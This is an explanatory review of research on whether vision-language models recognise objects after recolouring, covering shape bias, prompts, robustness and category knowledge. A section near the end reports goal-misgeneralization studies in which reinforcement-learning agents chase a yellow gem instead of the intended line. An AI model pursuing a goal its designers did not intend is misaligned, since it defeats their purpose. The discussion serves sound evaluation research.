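There is more evidence about how VLMs name objects when shape conflicts with texture. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 1,200 pictures that combine the shape of one category with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. The models either chose from 16 categories or briefly described the picture.

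The researchers measured shape bias as a share of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

If a model answers "cat" for 50 pictures out of 100, "elephant" for 30 and something else for 20, its shape bias is 50/80, or 62.5%. The score leaves out the 20 other answers, so a model can have a high shape bias and still be wrong most of the time.

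People scored 96% on this measure, CLIP about 60%, and ResNet-50 22%. The VLMs scored between 53% and 74% when they chose from the list, and most relied on shape more than CLIP did, even though many used CLIP as their image encoder. These models date from 2024 or earlier.

These scores don't predict what happens when only the colour changes. The pictures were made with style transfer, which copies the fine patterns of one image onto another and usually its colours too. A strawberry recoloured blue keeps its seeds and glossy surface, so a model that relied heavily on texture might name it correctly despite a low shape bias. Elephant skin is also strong evidence for an elephant, whereas blue alone is only weak evidence for a blueberry.

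The study's results on prompts are more relevant. Gavrikov and colleagues moved the shape bias of one model, InternVL-Chat 1.1, between 49% and 72% by changing only the instructions, with little effect on overall accuracy. Asking for the texture generally had more effect than asking for the shape, perhaps because the models already favoured shape. In an earlier experiment that the paper cites, instructions to ignore shape also lowered people's shape bias, from 96% to about 70%.

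Telling a model to "Identify the object by its shape" could raise its retention rate by steering it away from colour, so the main test should use a neutral question such as "What object is this?" A second run with the shape instruction would still be worthwhile. If a model calls a blue strawberry a "blueberry" when asked the neutral question but a "strawberry" when told to use shape, it can still recognise the strawberry but gives colour too much weight by default.

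Gavrikov and colleagues also found that the three models whose confidence they measured gave nearly all the probability to a single option. In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, the shape and the texture were the two most likely options for only 18% of the pictures, so the losing category usually wasn't the second choice. If models treat colour in the same way, the probability of "strawberry" may stay near 100% for several shades and then drop suddenly. A tester who uses token probabilities to look for a gradual decline would need to show the strawberry in many colours between red and blue.

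## What a kept or lost label shows about the learned concept

A model that calls a blue strawberry a strawberry has given one correct answer. It is tempting to conclude that the model has a robust concept of a strawberry. That would mean it recognises strawberries in colours it has never seen them in, recognises them after other kinds of change, and makes sensible judgements about them apart from naming them. The conclusion depends on at least six premises:

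1. Only the object's colour changed, and the model detected the new colour.
2. The model doesn't give the name to almost everything.
3. The model uses colour when colour defines the category.
4. The combination of object and colour was new to the model.
5. A model that copes with a new colour also copes with other changes.
6. The model's other judgements about the object are as stable as its name for it.

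If any of premises 1 to 3 is false, the answer is weak evidence even about colour. Premises 4 to 6 extend the claim to colours, changes and tasks that the test didn't include.

### Other explanations for a kept label

A model that accepts almost any name will also accept "strawberry" for a blue strawberry. Tests with foils rule out such overly broad labelling, as do tests with pairs of unrelated objects like those Tür and colleagues used. Free naming alone doesn't, since a model might call every small fruit a strawberry.

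A model might also keep the label because it ignores colour when it names things. It would then do very well on blue strawberries but badly on objects whose names depend on colour. Including some of those objects, such as a glass of red wine edited to look like white wine, controls for this. White wine is pale yellow, so a model can't get the name right by reporting the colour it sees. Asking what colour the strawberry is doesn't replace this control, because a model might report colours correctly when asked but not use them for naming.

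The model may also have seen blue strawberries in pretraining. To rule this out, the tester needs a combination of object and colour withheld from all of the model's training, or an object designed for the test.

### Other explanations for a lost label

When a model stops using the name, the colour may not be to blame, and even if it is, the model may not have made a mistake:

| Explanation | Control | Result that supports the explanation |
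|---|---|---|
| The edit damaged the object | Compare greyscale copies of the original and the edit | The model names only the original |
| The model gave a cautious answer | Ask a follow-up, such as "What kind of fruit?" | The model answers "strawberry" |
| The model misread the question | Ask it in different words | The model gives the right name |
| The category depends on colour | Ask people who haven't seen the original | Most people also reject the name |

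A cautious answer can be better than the expected one, but software that accepts only the exact name would mark it wrong. For example, a model might reply that the object looks like a strawberry but that the photograph is probably edited, because strawberries aren't blue.

Models are most likely to misread vague questions. A model might answer "What is this?" with "a digitally altered photo", which is true but doesn't name the object. Asking "What object is this?" makes that misreading less likely.

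If none of these explanations fits, the model probably relies on colour to recognise strawberries.

### Whether success with colour predicts success with other changes

A model that recognises a blue strawberry by its shape might also recognise a blurred one. Researchers have tested the related idea that image classifiers with a stronger shape bias classify damaged pictures more accurately.

An early study of this, *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2021), trained small networks to recognise 20 kinds of object. Some training pictures were outlines, and others had the style of a painting. Every network also trained on ordinary photographs and got about 87% of ordinary test pictures right. The researchers then tested the networks on 100 pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture, and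 on photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and frost.

| Main training pictures | Answers that followed shape (out of 100) | Accuracy on corrupted photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 11 | 64.7% |
| Photographs blended with painted outlines | 22 | 79.0% |
| Photographs in painting styles | 34 | 77.6% |
| Outlines | 46 | 62.0% |
| Outlines in painting styles | 55 | 71.8% |
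| Outlines, then photographs in painting styles | 62 | 71.6% |

The network trained on outlines followed shape four times as often as the one trained only on photographs, but it did slightly worse on corrupted pictures. Across the six networks, shape bias and accuracy on corrupted pictures were almost uncorrelated (rank correlation about −0.14). Mummadi and colleagues conclude that training on varied styles made the networks more robust, and that the stronger shape bias was mostly a by-product.

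They also adjusted only the parameters that rescale a network's internal signals. After this adjustment on painting-style pictures, the photograph-trained network classified 130 of 400 pictures by shape, up from 63. A separate adjustment on blurred pictures raised the network's accuracy on such pictures from 43% to 77%. The researchers infer that the network had already learned useful features but gave them little weight. A VLM that fails on blue strawberries might similarly have learned their shape but rely too much on colour.

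Newer evidence is mixed. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, trained networks on pictures that gradually gained sharpness, contrast and colour, as human vision does after birth. Shape bias and robustness rose together. On pictures heavily corrupted by noise, blur or bad weather, the networks were about twice as accurate as ordinary ones. But the training changed both shape bias and robustness, so this doesn't show that one caused the other.

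Introducing colour gradually contributed little to the stronger shape bias. Gradual changes in contrast alone raised the bias from 34% to 73%, and gradual changes in contrast, sharpness and colour together raised it to 85%. Gradual changes in sharpness and colour without contrast raised it only to 44%.

Lu and colleagues also warn that a high shape-bias score doesn't guarantee that a network recognises whole shapes. A network trained on painting-style pictures scored high on shape bias but recognised only 14% of abstract shapes hidden in scenes, while Lu and colleagues' own most shape-biased network recognised 36%.

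Other studies find no general link. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, compared 48 networks with the same architecture but different training. Overall, shape bias didn't predict how well a network handled new kinds of pictures, and networks with a stronger shape bias did worse on ordinary photographs. *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) reports that a stronger shape bias usually goes with better accuracy on pictures whose style has changed but worse accuracy on noisy ones.

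All of these studies measured shape against texture, so they test premise 5 only indirectly. Results for CLIP are closer to the question because they compare colour with other changes. *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation* (2022) tested a version of CLIP trained on two billion images:

| What varied | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (standard view) | 31.9% |
| Colour of the light | 31.9% |
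| Background | 26.8% |
| Size of the object | 18.2% |
| Pose of the object | 15.9% |

Changing the colour of the light made no difference to overall accuracy, but changing the object's pose halved it. Coloured light is a milder test than making a strawberry blue, because it tints the whole scene and doesn't change the object's own colour.

*Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) found that CLIP models were more robust than other image classifiers to variation in colour, shape and texture, but less robust to unusual poses and partly visible objects. Robustness also depends on the training data. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (2024) found that CLIP models trained on the LAION dataset were more robust to variation in shape than those trained on the WIT dataset, but less robust to variation in background and pose.

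Generative VLMs might behave differently. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested 155 VLMs on whether they judge an object's colour, shape and size correctly when lighting, viewing angle or distance changes. Average accuracy was 59% for colour, 72% for shape and 58% for size. Larger models tended to do better on all three, but model size explained only about 10% of the variation in the colour scores. The colour questions also test a different ability. A model passes if it recognises that a white wall is still white under yellow light, which doesn't show whether it would recognise a wall painted blue.

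Overall, the evidence is against premise 5 as a general rule. A tester who wants to claim that a model recognises blurred, rotated or partly hidden strawberries has to test those changes separately.

### When the name stays but other judgements change

A new colour could affect what else a model concludes about an object, even if the model's name for it never changes. Ide, Yamada and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect with written words in *Seeing Red, Thinking Bad*. They gave four VLMs pictures of short sentences that mixed praise and criticism, and asked whether each sentence was positive, neutral or negative. They then coloured some of the words without changing the text.

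Positive answers scored 1, neutral ones 0 and negative ones −1. For each colour scheme, the researchers subtracted the average score for the same sentences in black:

| Model | Largest rise | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| IDEFICS2-8B | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| LLaVA-Vicuna-7B | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| LLaVA-Mistral-7B | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Qwen2-VL's scores rose most when the positive words were green or blue and fell most when the negative words were red. A rise of 0.42 over 100 sentences could mean that 42 answers changed from neutral to positive.

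The small changes for the two LLaVA models may reflect little use of the text in the pictures rather than good judgement. In a separate test with questions about longer passages, both models scored about 0.05 out of 1, compared with 0.75 for Qwen2-VL. Qwen2-VL's sensitivity to colour depended on the task. When longer texts put all the praise in one half and all the criticism in the other, its answer always followed the second half and colour had no effect.

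Ide and colleagues tested how well the models read words at different levels of contrast, but not in different colours, so misreading may have contributed to the changes. Misreading probably doesn't explain all of them, because even the strongest red was dark against a white background. Some of the changes may not have been mistakes, since writers do use colour for emphasis.

The study used coloured words, so it doesn't show that recolouring a strawberry would have the same effect. But it suggests follow-up questions for after the model has named the fruit. Colour shouldn't affect the model's answer about whether the seeds are on the outside, but it might reasonably affect the answer about whether the fruit is safe to eat, because a blue strawberry could be mouldy. If a model calls the fruit a strawberry but answers that its seeds are on the inside, like a blueberry's, recolouring has affected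 the model's other judgements more than the label.

### Testing what else the model connects to a category

Knowing a category also includes knowing how it relates to other categories, for example that crows are birds. *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models* (Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda et al., 2026) tests whether a VLM can apply such knowledge to pictures after learning it only from text.

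In one study, researchers connected an image encoder trained without text to a language model, and trained only the small network between them. They used photographs from 1,216 specific categories, with questions such as "Is there a crow in this image?" In the strictest version, no training question mentioned any of the 53 broader categories, such as "bird". The researchers then asked the model about those broader categories using new photographs.

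In principle, a model could pass by applying a rule that anything labelled "crow" is a bird, whatever it looks like. To test this, the researchers trained other versions with the labels swapped. Some swaps stayed within a broader category, so penguin photographs might be labelled "crow". Others crossed categories, so kayak photographs might be labelled "crow", and the correct answer to "Is this a bird?" for a kayak photograph became "yes".

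These are the results for the largest language model they used, Qwen3-8B. The score averages separate results for "yes" and "no" answers, with a maximum of 100:

| Training labels | Score on broader categories |
|---|---|
| Correct | 78.4 |
| Swapped within broader categories | 79.8 |
| Swapped across broader categories | 50.0 |
| Always giving the more common answer | 39.2 |

A score of 50 is about what random guessing would give, so whether the language model applied the rule depended on the pictures. It extended "bird" successfully only when the pictures in the category looked reasonably alike.

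The pictures didn't have to look like birds, though. In a smaller experiment, the researchers swapped labels between whole categories, such as birds and school supplies. The score was 51.5, compared with 57.5 without the swap, and the difference was not statistically significant.

The result for swaps within categories is the most relevant to recolouring. A model trained to call penguins crows still did as well on questions about birds as a model trained with the correct labels. It could connect "crow" to "bird" even though it had learned the wrong appearance for crows. A recolouring test checks whether a model can get from an object's appearance to its name, but not what else the model connects to that name, so success on one test is poor evidence of success on the other.

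A tester could recolour an object and ask whether it belongs to a broader category. A blue strawberry is a poor choice, because a model that mistook it for a blueberry would still be right to call it a fruit. An orange recoloured bright yellow-green would work better, because a model that mistook it for a tennis ball should say it isn't a fruit.

Xu and colleagues caution that their models were fairly small and trained only on simple yes/no questions. Commercial VLMs train on many other tasks, so they may connect pictures and categories differently.

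### When a category guides action

A system might also have to act on what it recognises, for example by finding an object and moving towards it. The best-known experiment in which colour and shape conflict in this way used small reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error to earn a reward. These agents don't process language, so the experiment can illustrate the problem but can't show how common it is in VLMs.

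Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then tested it in mazes containing a red line and a yellow gem. The agent went to the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, not counting those where it had to cross the line to reach the gem. The new objects affected its choice of target but not its ability to navigate.

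The yellow line left it unclear whether the target was defined by colour or shape, just as the meaning of "dax" is unclear if every example is a green cube. The agent's choice was a mistake only if its designers wanted it to find lines.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents to find out why agents prefer a yellow gem to a red line. They noticed that shrinking the picture for the agent had made lines invisible about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time. After they removed this difference by using simpler mazes and new images of the objects, the first agent they trained still preferred the yellow gem.

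They then trained 100 agents, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the network's starting weights and the training mazes. Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred the line when it was green.

The explanation seems to lie in the objects' RGB values. Yellow is high in both red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line using either value:

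| Object | Red value | Green value | Blue value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow gem | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| Red line | 255 | 0 | 0 |
| Green line | 0 | 255 | 0 |

An agent that looks for high red values would be drawn to the yellow gem rather than a green line. One that looks for high green values could detect both, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that these were the agents that chose the line. In a further test on black backgrounds, agents' preferences between green and red lines explained 56% of the variation in how strongly they preferred the gem to a red line, so which colour value an agent looks for accounts for much, but not all, of its behaviour.

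A tester who used only red lines would have concluded that the agents follow colour, while one who used only green lines might have concluded that many follow shape. This is a good reason to test VLMs with more than one new colour, although they are unlikely to depend so heavily on a single colour value. Ramanauskas and Şimşek note that the effect may matter only in toy problems, because few real objects have such pure colours.

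In another experiment, the researchers trained 512 agents to find a white line, again changing only the seed. Just one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. A developer who trained a single agent could get that one by chance and draw the wrong conclusion about the training method. Most testers can't retrain a large VLM even once, so they should limit their claims to the version they tested.

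### A verdict on one invented result

Suppose a tester asks one VLM to name 100 familiar objects in their usual colours and then in blue. People who haven't seen the originals can name every blue object. The model's results are as follows:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Named correctly in the usual colour | 90 of 100 |
| Of those 90, still named correctly in blue | 81 |
| Of those 90, still named correctly after repainting in the usual colour | 88 |
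| Of those 81 blue objects, colour reported as blue | 78 |
| Foils in the usual colour given the object's name | 4 of 100 |
| Drinks and signal lights correctly renamed after a colour change | 19 of 20 |

The model kept 90% of its correct names, with a margin of error from about 82% to 95%. It usually detected the blue, rarely gave the names to foils, and used colour when the name depended on it, so premises 1 to 3 hold well enough. At most, these results support the claim that this version of the model can recognise most of these familiar objects when they are blue, without ignoring colour or overusing their names.

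These results don't support the further claim that the model can recognise a familiar object in a colour it has never seen on that object, because the test didn't establish that any of the blue objects were new to the model.
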